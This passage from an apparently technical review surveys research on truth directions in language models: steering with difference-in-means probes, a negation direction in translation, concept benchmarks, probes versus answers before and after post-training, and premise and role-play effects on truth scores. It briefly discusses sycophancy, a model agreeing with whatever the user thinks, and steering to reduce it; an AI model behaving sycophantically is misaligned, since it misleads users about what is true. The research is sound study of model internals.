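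The directions came from bare statements about cities or numbers, and the test statements were about what Spanish words mean. Each test prompt contained two labelled examples, then the statement, then "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once would make the probe score the average false training statement the same as the average true one. For a difference-in-means probe, the scaled direction is the difference between the two averages.

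Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The normalised effect on false statements is

(*D* for steered false statements − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and used the mirror image of the formula. The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

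| Training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two rows for cities help distinguish core truth from truth value. The direction from cities alone combines **t**_G and **t**_P, and adding negated cities leaves only **t**_G. If the model's answer depended on core truth, removing **t**_P should have weakened the steering. The steering became stronger in all four columns, which suggests that the answer depends on truth value.

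The number statements gave the opposite result in the 13B model, where training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements cut the effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, since the probe trained on both forms classified the Spanish statements more accurately. Scaling may explain part of the drop, because true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two forms in this model, so pooling them leaves a short **t**_G that steers the model only weakly. But if the effects of the two directions roughly add up, **t**_P produced the other 0.45 of the original effect. That would mean a direction that reverses between "larger" and "smaller" can make the model call a wrong translation true.

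Neither comparison is decisive, because every statement they steered was affirmative and a direction that changed only core truth could also have scored 1. Repeating the experiment on their dataset of negated Spanish statements would have distinguished a truth-value direction from a core-truth direction. Adding a truth-value direction should make the model more likely to call a negated statement true. Adding a core-truth direction should make it less likely to do so, provided the model has not yet combined core truth with the "not".

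In the last row of the table, steering along the direction derived from likely and unlikely text made the model treat false statements as true about as well as some of the truth directions did, so a large effect doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark think this result may be due to the close correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements.

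A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well its direction steers a model either. Logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as well as difference-in-means, but the direction it learned from the cities dataset had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model. More recently, Ying and colleagues steered with directions that capture truth in general and with directions specific to one kind of truth. Most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, while the general ones made it slightly less truthful, by 0.07 on average on their measure. They conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

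### When steering changes only the answer

A direction that only made the model more likely to output "TRUE" would pass both halves of Marks and Tegmark's test, because adding it would change the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" and subtracting it would do the reverse. They took their directions from statements presented without a request to judge them, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

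The same problem affects *From Directions to Cones* (2025), where the model answers "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. The researchers add a candidate truth direction to turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, and remove it to turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones. A direction that only made "Yes" more likely would have both effects. As a useful control, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the change in the log probability of the correct answer with the change for randomly chosen tokens. This would detect a vector that disturbs all words alike, but not one that favours agreement.

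Such directions exist. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user thinks. The direction was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Buchan tested it on contradictory opinions, with the user claiming in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another the opposite.

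On topics where the unsteered model agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. But it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a baseline of 96%. So the direction lowered "yes" answers in general, though much less where the model had a fact to rely on. The experiment covered only one small model and 25 topics, but it supports testing steering on true statements as well as false ones. If Buchan had tested only "the Earth is flat", the side effect would not have shown up, because the model almost never agreed with that statement even without steering.

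### A direction for "not"

The clearest case of steering that reverses a claim comes from translation. For *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 sentence pairs in each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese). The sentences in a pair differ only in negation, as in "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". They used 150 pairs per language to find a direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No verb or adjective appears in more than one of these groups.

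The direction is the average activation of the negated sentences minus that of the affirmative ones, taken at the word that "not" applies to. While the model translated a new sentence, they added this direction to every token of that sentence at one layer. Adding it should put a "not" into the translation, and subtracting it should take one out. They counted a translation as a success only if it changed polarity, stayed in the right language, wasn't repetitive nonsense and kept enough of the original wording.

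Across six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, adding the direction inserted a negation in 60% to 99% of translations, and subtracting it removed one in 75% to 100%. Random directions of the same length inserted no negations in the typical run and removed one at most 8% of the time. The rates for adding negation are the stronger evidence, because damage to the activations can evidently make a model drop a "not" but not add one.

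A direction from one language also worked in the others, with average success rates between 80% and 95% depending on the model. They then took the English direction in three of the models and tried it on four further languages (Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian) and on 216 longer, natural sentences in the original four:

| Model | New languages, adding | New languages, removing | Natural sentences, adding | Natural sentences, removing |
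|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97–100% | 94–99% | 91–95% | 99–100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98–100% | 95–99% | 84–88% | 98–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86–98% | 88–95% | 58–86% | 65–95% |

The rates for natural sentences are probably a few points too high. A language model judged the translations. When people checked 1,728 of its judgements for Gemma-3-4B, they rejected 106 translations that it had accepted and accepted only 3 that it had rejected.

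Nguyen and colleagues also report that the effect extends beyond explicit negation. In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with an English antonym such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. But the Chinese originals all contained an explicit "not", and the steering took place there. The result shows that the model's choice of English wording doesn't matter much. It is weak evidence about whether steering would work the same way on "unwilling" in the original.

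The side effects of steering depend on its strength, *α*. At layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, adding negation to English sentences worked 9% of the time with *α* = 2 and 97% with *α* = 4, but only 67% with *α* = 6, presumably because the stronger steering began to damage the translation. Probes detected negation perfectly over a wide range of layers, but steering worked best in a narrower range in the first half of the network.

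#### Why this direction is polarity and not truth

Nguyen and colleagues introduce negation as the reversal of a proposition's truth value, so it is tempting to read their direction as pointing from true to false. The algebra shows why it doesn't. When a sentence with core truth *c* gains a "not", its truth value goes from *c* to −*c*, and its activation changes by

−2*c* **t**_G + **n**

where **n** is whatever "not" adds to every sentence. Nobody, including the model, can know whether "She is at the store" is true, so the first term should average out to roughly zero over 150 such pairs. That leaves **n**, which is much like the direction **p** in the classifier TTPD with its sign reversed. Had they built the pairs from known facts, with the affirmative sentence always true, *c* would have been +1 throughout and the direction would have mixed negation with falsehood.

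Their results with sparse autoencoders support this reading. In Gemma-3-4B, a single feature controlled negation with a success rate of at least 91% in all four languages, and it was active mainly on the negation words. The feature marks the presence of a negation word, so it carries information about a statement's polarity but not about the facts.

Adding the direction to "Paris is in France" should therefore produce a false translation, and adding it to "Paris is in Australia" should produce a true one. The experiment shows that adding a direction shared by many languages can make a model reverse a sentence's claim while keeping its topic. It doesn't show that the model accepts either version as true, because a translator can translate a sentence accurately without believing it.

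### Scoring a concept by whether it appears

Researchers steer along concept directions more often than along negation directions, and they usually score the result by whether the concept appears in the output. The standard benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts and mainly uses Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model writes responses that include the concept, and ordinary responses from the model to be steered serve as the contrast. One of the methods tested uses the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses.

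The steered model then answers general instructions unrelated to the concept. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2. The concept score measures how clearly the concept appears, and the scoring model is instructed to ignore grammar and logical coherence. The instruction score measures whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, and the fluency score measures how natural it sounds. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

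None of these scores depends on what the answer claims. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer could state that the bridge is in San Francisco, deny it, or mention that some people have never heard of the bridge, and get full marks for the concept each time. A direction that made the model deny everything about the bridge would score as well as one that made it assert things. Training encourages directions that represent a topic, in the sense used for the sentences about Paris, because the data contrast text that includes the concept with text that doesn't.

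AxBench measures how well people can control what a model writes about, so this is not a flaw in the benchmark. On that measure, prompting the model scored 0.894 and steering with the difference-in-means direction scored 0.239. AxBench also gives more evidence that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. A linear probe detected concepts almost as well as difference-in-means (an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.942), but scored only 0.098 when used for steering.

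Newer evaluations have mostly kept the same approach. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scores steering by whether the output better expresses the concept while remaining fluent and following the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instructs human raters to give credit for a concept even when it is forced into an unrelated topic, and to ignore whether the answer is correct. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) criticises AxBench for checking for side effects only on fluency and instruction following. Another side effect worth checking would be a change in which claims the model makes.

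### What a steering test of commitment needs

To show that steering changes what a model accepts, a researcher has to apply the same direction, at the same strength, to a statement and its negation. Suppose again that the direction is meant to make the model accept that Paris is in Australia, perhaps because it comes from prompts with and without that premise. The possible explanations predict different changes:

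| What the direction changes | Calls "Paris is in Australia" true | Calls "Paris is not in Australia" true | Says yes when asked if "Paris is in Australia" is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance that Paris is in Australia | more often | less often | less often |
| The truth value of whatever statement the model has just read | more often | more often | less often |
| A preference for "true" and "yes" | more often | more often | more often |
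| The topic of Australia | no consistent change | no consistent change | no consistent change |

The middle two columns can be turned into a measurement. Let Δ₊ be the change that steering makes to the log odds of "true" over "false" for the affirmative statement, and Δ₋ the change for its negation. Then

effect on the claim = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

effect on the answer = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

If steering raises the log odds by 3 for the affirmative statement and by 1 for the negated one, the effect on the claim is 1 and the effect on the answer is 2. A study that tested only the affirmative statement would find a change of 3 and might attribute all of it to the claim. The question about falsehood is still needed because the effect on the answer combines a preference for "true" with a change in the represented truth value.

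In free text, the scoring has to distinguish affirming a claim from mentioning it. For each response, a judge can record whether it mentions Paris being in Australia and, if so, whether it affirms the claim, denies it or does neither. If steering raised mentions from 10 to 60 per hundred responses and affirmations from 5 to 30, the model would affirm the claim six times as often, but the share of mentions that affirm it would still be half. The steering may therefore have changed only the topic. The judge in the translation study did something similar, reporting polarity separately from whether the two translations described the same event.

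The test also needs prompts whose answers should stay the same. When Doan and colleagues copied polarity between prompts, they included cases where the assumptions were irrelevant to the claim. The correct answer in those cases remained "cannot be determined" even if the copied activations came from a prompt whose answer was "true", so a direction that only transferred the answer would have failed. For the claim about Paris, questions about where Sydney or Berlin is would serve as similar controls.

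None of these steering studies meets all the conditions. Buchan comes closest by testing contradictory claims, but was looking for agreement with the user. Even a direction that passed on both "Paris is in Australia" and its negation might have changed only how the model classifies sentences containing "Paris" and "Australia". If steering had made the model treat the claim as true, the model should also place Paris in the southern hemisphere when the question doesn't mention Australia.

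## When activations register the negation and answers do not

A probe can recover the truth of a negated statement from a model's activations even when the model answers incorrectly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with answers before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or only how it turns that representation into an answer, called the readout. Most of the study concerns whether models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Those texts can't be published, so Laubrock added a test that anyone can repeat, using Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities.

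### Probes and answers in six model families

The six open-weight base models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock gave each one and its final post-trained version the same plain prompt. For three of them, the developers had also released the version produced by supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

The negated dataset contains 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. One of the true statements is "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, gives the statement, requests a one-word answer and ends with "Answer:". The model's score for a statement is the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over two versions of the prompt that name the options in opposite orders. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the prompt's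 last token, two thirds of the way through the network. It is tested on pairs that it was not trained on.

To compare answers with probes, Laubrock converted both to sensitivity, or *d*′, a measure from the psychology of perception:

*d*′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with the same spread, *d*′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A value of 0 means guessing, and a negative value means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Perfect ranking would make *d*′ infinite, so Laubrock capped it at a maximum that depends on the number of statements, here 4.54.

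| Model | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

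The probe ranked the negated statements perfectly in every base model, but the models' answers often did not. OLMo 2's *d*′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and Apertus's *d*′ of −0.88 to about 0.27, so Apertus leaned further towards "True" when the negated statement was false than when it was true. Both base models answered "False" almost every time, but that bias can't explain a negative *d*′ because it shifts the scores of true and false statements alike. Both models also judged the affirmative versions almost perfectly, so they didn't lack the facts.

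Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and 4.54 in Apertus, and the later stages of post-training changed little. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already ranked the negated statements perfectly. Laubrock suggests this is probably because their pretraining data included text that resembled instructions. Post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

The Gemma 3 results look like further cases of repair, but the two base models gave "True" and "False" together only 18% and 25% of their probability, below the 30% Laubrock normally required. When a model gives both words so little probability, its preference between them may be poor evidence of how it would classify the statement. The clear evidence for a gap between probe and answer therefore comes from two of the six families.

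On affirmative statements about a wide range of facts, the base OLMo 2's answers scored 1.79 and its probe 2.15, and post-training raised the answers only to 1.84. The base model's answers were already close to the probe's score, so they were probably limited by which facts the model had learned. With negated statements about cities, by contrast, the base models had learned the facts but failed to apply the "not".

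### Why one probe succeeds and another inverts

The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they look. Every statement the probe was trained on contains "not", so a statement's truth value is always the opposite of its core truth. The probe could therefore score 4.54 by reading core truth and reversing it. Laubrock takes the scores to show that the model has combined the fact with the negation, but they would be the same if the base models represented only which cities are in which countries.

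A second probe helps settle this. Laubrock trained it only on the affirmative statements, using activations from the same version of the model, and then applied it to the negated ones. In the base models it ranked them backwards, with a *d*′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, *d*′ was +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

The two probes can disagree about the same activations because they use different directions. The probe trained on negated statements can learn **t**_N = **t**_G − **t**_P itself, and it succeeds whenever **t**_N is long compared with the scatter. The probe trained on affirmative statements learns something close to **t**_A = **t**_G + **t**_P, so its score on negated statements depends on the angle between the two directions. If the scatter along both is similar,

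*d*′ of the affirmative-trained probe / *d*′ of the negation-trained probe ≈ cos(**t**_A, **t**_N)

A cosine of −1 would mean that the activations carry only core truth, along one direction for all statements, while +1 would mean that they carry only truth value.

The capped scores of 4.54 can't be used in this formula, but Laubrock also measured the distance between the average true and false negated activations at layer 21, in standard deviations and without a cap. Dividing the second probe's scores by these distances gives a rough estimate of the cosine:

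| Model | Distance between true and false negated statements | *d*′ of the affirmative-trained probe | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 9.5 | −1.28 | −0.13 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | 7.7 | +0.69 | +0.09 |
| Apertus, base | 7.9 | −1.43 | −0.18 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | 14.2 | +3.05 | +0.21 |

All four values are far from −1, so the base models' activations probably contain more than core truth. The activations seem to separate true from false negated statements mostly along a different direction from the one for affirmative statements, so a linear probe trained on both kinds should be able to classify both. Laubrock is therefore probably right that the truth value is available, although the perfect scores don't establish it. The estimate is rough because the second probe was a logistic regression and the scatter may differ between directions. Training one probe on both kinds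 of statement would be a better test.

The cosines also suggest that fine-tuning changed less at this position than the change of sign implies. **t**_P was slightly longer than **t**_G before fine-tuning and slightly shorter afterwards, and this modest shift was enough to turn an inverted ranking into a correct one.

Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers followed the direction learned from affirmative statements, but did not check this for individual statements. The explanation is plausible for Apertus, where the answers and the second probe both ranked negated statements backwards. In OLMo 2, the probe also ranked them backwards but the answers were weakly correct, so the answers must have depended on something else as well. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2's answers were again much better than this probe.

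Steering gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning connected the models' answers to the direction that separates true from false negated statements. Moving the activations along this direction at the last token shifted the fine-tuned models' answers the right way, and by more than control directions did. In the base models, the effect was not reliably larger than that of the controls. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, because a direction taken from the place where a model forms its answer will largely reproduce the pattern of its answers.

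### Joining the layers of two versions

To find where fine-tuning had made the difference, Laubrock used model stitching, which passes the output of the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The output needs no conversion because both versions started from the same pretrained weights. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same versions on the statements about varied facts, which the original versions judged about equally well. The hybrids' scores stayed within 0.08 of the range between the two originals' scores.

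On 300 pairs of negated statements, where the maximum *d*′ is 4.15, the hybrids gave these results:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base | All base | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| All fine-tuned | All fine-tuned | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 base | Fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 base | Fine-tuned | 0.38 | −0.94 |

Replacing the first 8 layers with base layers did no harm, but replacing the first 16 undid the repair. The important changes must therefore involve layers 9 to 16 of these 32-layer models. In Apertus, 12 fine-tuned layers combined with 20 base layers were enough to give perfect answers, and 8 fine-tuned layers produced part of the improvement.

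Zhou and colleagues traced many wrong completions to late attention heads that favour associated words. That preference can't be the main reason the base Apertus fails here, because its upper layers answered perfectly once they received suitable input from the lower layers. The tasks differ, however, since judging "Bokaro is not in China" doesn't require the model to name a country.

However, the location of the change depends on the task. For judgements about who wrote a text, stitching suggested that the change was in earlier layers, and some hybrids did better or worse than both original models. The method shows which layers' weights are enough to reproduce a difference between the models, but not that those layers compute the answer on their own.

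### Patching between two versions of a model

Activation patching can separate the positions in the prompt. Here the two runs use the same prompt, but one uses the base model and the other the fine-tuned model. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at one layer, either at the statement's own tokens or at the tokens after it, which contain only the request for a one-word answer and "Answer:". The effect is the share of the repair that the copy transfers:

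(*d*′ with the patch − *d*′ of the base model) / (*d*′ of the fine-tuned model − *d*′ of the base model)

On 100 pairs, the base OLMo 2 scored 0.34 and the fine-tuned version scored 3.09. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model raised the base model's score to 2.59, an increase equal to 82% of the difference between the two models.

| Layer of OLMo 2 | Statement's tokens | Tokens after the statement |
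|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The repair first appears mainly at the statement and then moves to the words that follow it. From layer 20 onwards, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model transfers none of the repair, while copying those for the last token of the prompt alone transfers about 89%. Copying in the opposite direction shows the same shift, as the base model's activations for the statement cut the fine-tuned model's *d*′ from 3.09 to 1.38 at layer 12, but only to 2.92 at layer 16.

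In Apertus, by contrast, the statement tokens never transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after the statement transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have mostly changed how OLMo 2 represents the negated statement and how Apertus uses the statement to compute its answer.

Laubrock then ran the same test on the two Gemma 3 models, although they gave the answer words low probabilities. The statement's tokens transferred at most 19% of the repair in the 4B model and 45% in the 12B model. Yet in the 4B model, copying the base version's statement activations into the post-trained version removed nearly all of the repair, so the improved statement representation was necessary but not sufficient. In the 12B model, the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48. In all four models, the tokens after the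 statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onwards.

These percentages show where the difference is at a given layer, which may not be where it began. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement have already attended to it in every earlier layer, so a patch at those tokens includes any information they received from it. Laubrock notes that copying the statement's activations at all layers up to a given depth would separate where the difference began from where it is at that depth, but did not run this test.

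"Represented but misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, the base model's later layers could use the fine-tuned representation of the statement without any change to those layers. The perfect probe score before fine-tuning did not indicate that the representation would need to change.

### Putting the question after the statement

The prompts so far ask for a truth judgment before giving the statement. Laubrock also tested prompts with the question after the statement. The base models did worse, with *d*′ falling to −0.14 in OLMo 2 and −2.13 in Apertus. The fine-tuned versions still scored 3.42 and 4.54, so their success doesn't depend on the question coming first.

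Putting the question after the statement also helps show what changed in OLMo 2, because a later question can't affect the activations at the statement. Copying those activations from the fine-tuned model still transferred 36% of the repair at layer 10, 75% at layer 12 and 61% at layer 14. Fine-tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements in general, whether or not it has already been asked to judge them.

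In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred none of the repair at any layer with this order, and at layers 8 to 12 they inverted the base model's ranking further. Activations from the tokens after the statement transferred part of the repair from layer 4 and all of it from layer 12. Those tokens included the question, but the question line alone had no effect in OLMo 2, which suggests that the request to answer and the final "Answer:" matter more than the question's words.

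### What fine-tuning may have taught

The fine-tuning data could explain why the answers improved. Laubrock searched the data for requests to judge whether a statement is true and found 2,685 in OLMo 2's data and an estimated 2,300 in Apertus's. Many of the requests in Apertus's data involved mathematical statements containing negations. The search found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. On that task, post-training made the answers worse, lowering *d*′ by an average of 0.34 across the six families.

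An experiment on authorship shows that such examples can have a large effect. Laubrock fine-tuned the base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labelled with who wrote them. The model's answers on new articles reached a *d*′ of 4.28 when the labels were correct, compared with 0.13 when they were random. The correctly trained model did worse than chance on short chat messages, where the signs of AI writing were different. There was no equivalent experiment for negation, so the link between true-or-false questions and the repair is only a correlation. Mathematical problems that benefit from careful reading could also have caused the repair.

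The earlier paper *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of a model have very similar truth directions, and that a probe trained on the base version still works on the others. This is compatible with Laubrock's results, because the direction learned from one set of statements can stay the same while negated statements change position along it. To detect such a change, a researcher has to test the probe on negated statements before and after post-training.

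### Whether the reading position explains the conflict with layer sweeps

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements recover their accuracy on negated ones by the middle layers, but Laubrock's probes on base models were still inverted two thirds of the way through the layers. The type of model and the token position might explain the difference. Poulis and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models and, like Bürger and colleagues, mainly used activations at the end of the statement. Laubrock's inverted probes used activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

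The difference in training is a good explanation, since in both OLMo 2 and Apertus the probe's ranking changed from backwards to correct after supervised fine-tuning, with the prompt and the reading position unchanged. The reading position is a less convincing explanation. When Poulis and colleagues asked for a judgement, their prompt also ended with "Answer:", yet at layer 25, probes trained on affirmative statements in that format still transferred well to negated ones. Reading the end of the prompt therefore doesn't by itself reverse the ranking.

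Doan and colleagues provide separate evidence against the position as an explanation. In Phi-4 Mini, as in Qwen3-8B, information about whether the two polarities agree was still usable at the position where the model answers, while the claim's own polarity had faded, so the last position should, if anything, favour the combined truth value over the separate polarities. But Phi-4 Mini is a post-trained model that they chose because it did the task well, so it may not resemble a base model that fails.

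Training doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Marks and Tegmark's city probe transferred fairly well to negated statements in LLaMA-2-13B, a base model, so some transfer is possible without post-training. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee good transfer, because a probe trained on affirmative statements in OLMo 2 reached an AUROC of only about 0.69, while the model's answers were almost perfect.

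The two studies also have no models in common. Training the same probe at every layer and at both positions in OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish between the explanations. The patching results suggest that fine-tuning will considerably improve transfer at the end of the statement in OLMo 2, beginning around layers 10 to 14, but will improve it much less in Apertus, where most of the change appears only after the statement has ended.

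## From truth value to commitment: premises, roles and trained beliefs

Suppose a story opens with "In this world, Paris is in Australia", and a character later says that Paris is south of the equator. A model could represent the remark as false, as following from the story's premise, or as something this character would say. The model might also answer later questions as if Paris were in Australia, which would show a commitment of its own. Finding a truth value with a probe doesn't show which of these other things the model represents, or whether it will act on any of them.

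To separate truth value from commitment, researchers have varied what the text asserts, which character the model plays, which documents it trains on and which answers it has already given. In each case, a probe may instead be responding to plausibility (how likely a statement sounds) or coherence (how well it fits the text so far), both of which usually correlate with truth.

### Premises that the text affirms or denies

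In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a premise changes the truth score of a later hypothesis. One dataset describes pictures that the model can't see. The prompt labels the description "Four children are playing in some water" either correct or incorrect, then gives the hypothesis "The children are wet". The other dataset consists of school science questions. Its premises are facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is that a particular answer is right. Calling a quoted sentence incorrect denies all of it, so the design avoids the scope problems that a "not" inside the sentence can cause.

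Let *p*₀ be the hypothesis's truth score without a premise, *p*₊ its score after a premise that the prompt calls correct, and *p*₋ its score after one that the prompt calls incorrect. The premise effect is *p*₊ − *p*₀. Schouten and colleagues define five errors:

- SV is the size of any premise effect that goes the wrong way, such as a supporting premise that lowers the score.
- E1 is the change caused by a premise made of random letters, as a multiple of the premise effect.
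- E2 is the same for a premise that has nothing to do with the hypothesis.
- E3 is the share of the premise effect that survives when the prompt calls the premise incorrect.
- E4 is the difference between *p*₋ and *p*₊, again as a multiple of the premise effect.

E3 and E4 both depend on the ratio *r* = (*p*₋ − *p*₀) / (*p*₊ − *p*₀). E3 is *r*, or 0 if *r* is negative, and E4 is |1 − *r*|, so no model can score zero on both. If a model accepts what the text says about a premise, denying a supporting premise should remove or reverse its support, which makes E3 zero. If a model relies on its trained belief about the premise instead, whether the text presents the premise as true or false should make no difference, so *r* is 1 and E4 is zero.

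The table gives results for difference-in-means probes on the Llama 2 models. Schouten and colleagues trained these probes on prompts with affirmed premises. The scores after a premise are for hypotheses that the premise supports. E3 and E4 are averages over individual pairs, so they can't be calculated exactly from the other columns.

| Model and dataset | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | E3 | E4 |
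|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| 13B, science | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| 7B, pictures | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 13B, pictures | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

On the science questions, calling the premises incorrect removed nearly all their support. The models had probably learned many of these facts, so the truth score seems to have followed the text's assertions even when they contradicted that knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that the score reflects what the text is committed to.

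In the picture results, most of the support for a hypothesis remained when the text called the description incorrect. On Schouten and colleagues' scheme, this would mean that the models relied on their own beliefs about the premise, but they can't have had beliefs about a picture they had never seen. Association seems a better explanation, since any mention of children playing in water makes "The children are wet" fit the text, whether or not the text calls the description correct. The models' answers had the same problem. The 13B model gave supported hypotheses a probability of 0.65 after a "correct" description and 0.64 after an "incorrect" one, compared with an average of 0.48 without a description. This may be partly reasonable, since people who call a description incorrect often mean that only a detail is wrong.

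The other scores are also a reason for caution. For probes that Schouten and colleagues trained without premises on the 7B model, random letters and unrelated sentences often moved the truth score about as far as a real premise did. Training with premises reduced these errors to about 0.4 to 0.8 times the premise effect. E1 and E2 count changes in either direction, so some of this movement may be noise, but it is still large for a measure that is supposed to track belief.

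Training with affirmed premises can also teach the probe to detect coherence with the preceding text, because the true hypotheses in such data are the ones that fit that text. Probes trained without premises couldn't learn this from their training data, and they still responded to premises, though less strongly. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both accurate and insensitive to the premises, so a researcher can't recover a context-free truth value by choosing a different layer.

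Instruction tuning also seems to matter. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards E4 errors than the base version, meaning its truth scores depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with what it otherwise represents as true. Tuning could also just make the model better at applying the word "incorrect", much as fine-tuning improved the handling of "not" in Laubrock's experiments.

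#### Moving the premise along the truth direction

To test whether later processing uses the premise's truth score, Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's representations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. Scores fell for hypotheses that the premises supported and rose for those they contradicted. The model must therefore have combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis, because both scores would have fallen if "falseness" had simply spread from the premise to the text after it.

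The largest effect was a drop of about ten percentage points. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the score by 28 points in the same model, so moving the premise along this direction reproduced perhaps a third of the effect of denying it. Merely disrupting the premise would also pull both kinds of score towards the middle. The direction mattered to some extent, because interventions of equal size had less effect along the logistic regression direction than along the others. Random directions of the same length would be a cleaner control. The outcome was a probe score, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have answered differently.

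*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares the gap between true and false statements with and without a passage before them. Adding a passage generally widened the gap, and relevant passages usually changed it more than random ones. These results are more encouraging than the scores for E1 and E2, but they are averages over many statements and can hide erratic changes in individual ones. The comparison of relevant and random passages also used only the final layer. A wider gap shows that the model used the passage, but not that it treated the passage as true.

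### Characters with outdated beliefs

A model that plays Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the outputs of truth probes also shift toward the character's beliefs. They had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play ten historical figures and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they generated two kinds of claim that are false today. The character would have accepted the era-believed claims (for Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and rejected the era-false ones, which cover similar topics. Comparing the two keeps the present-day truth value fixed and varies only whether the character would agree.

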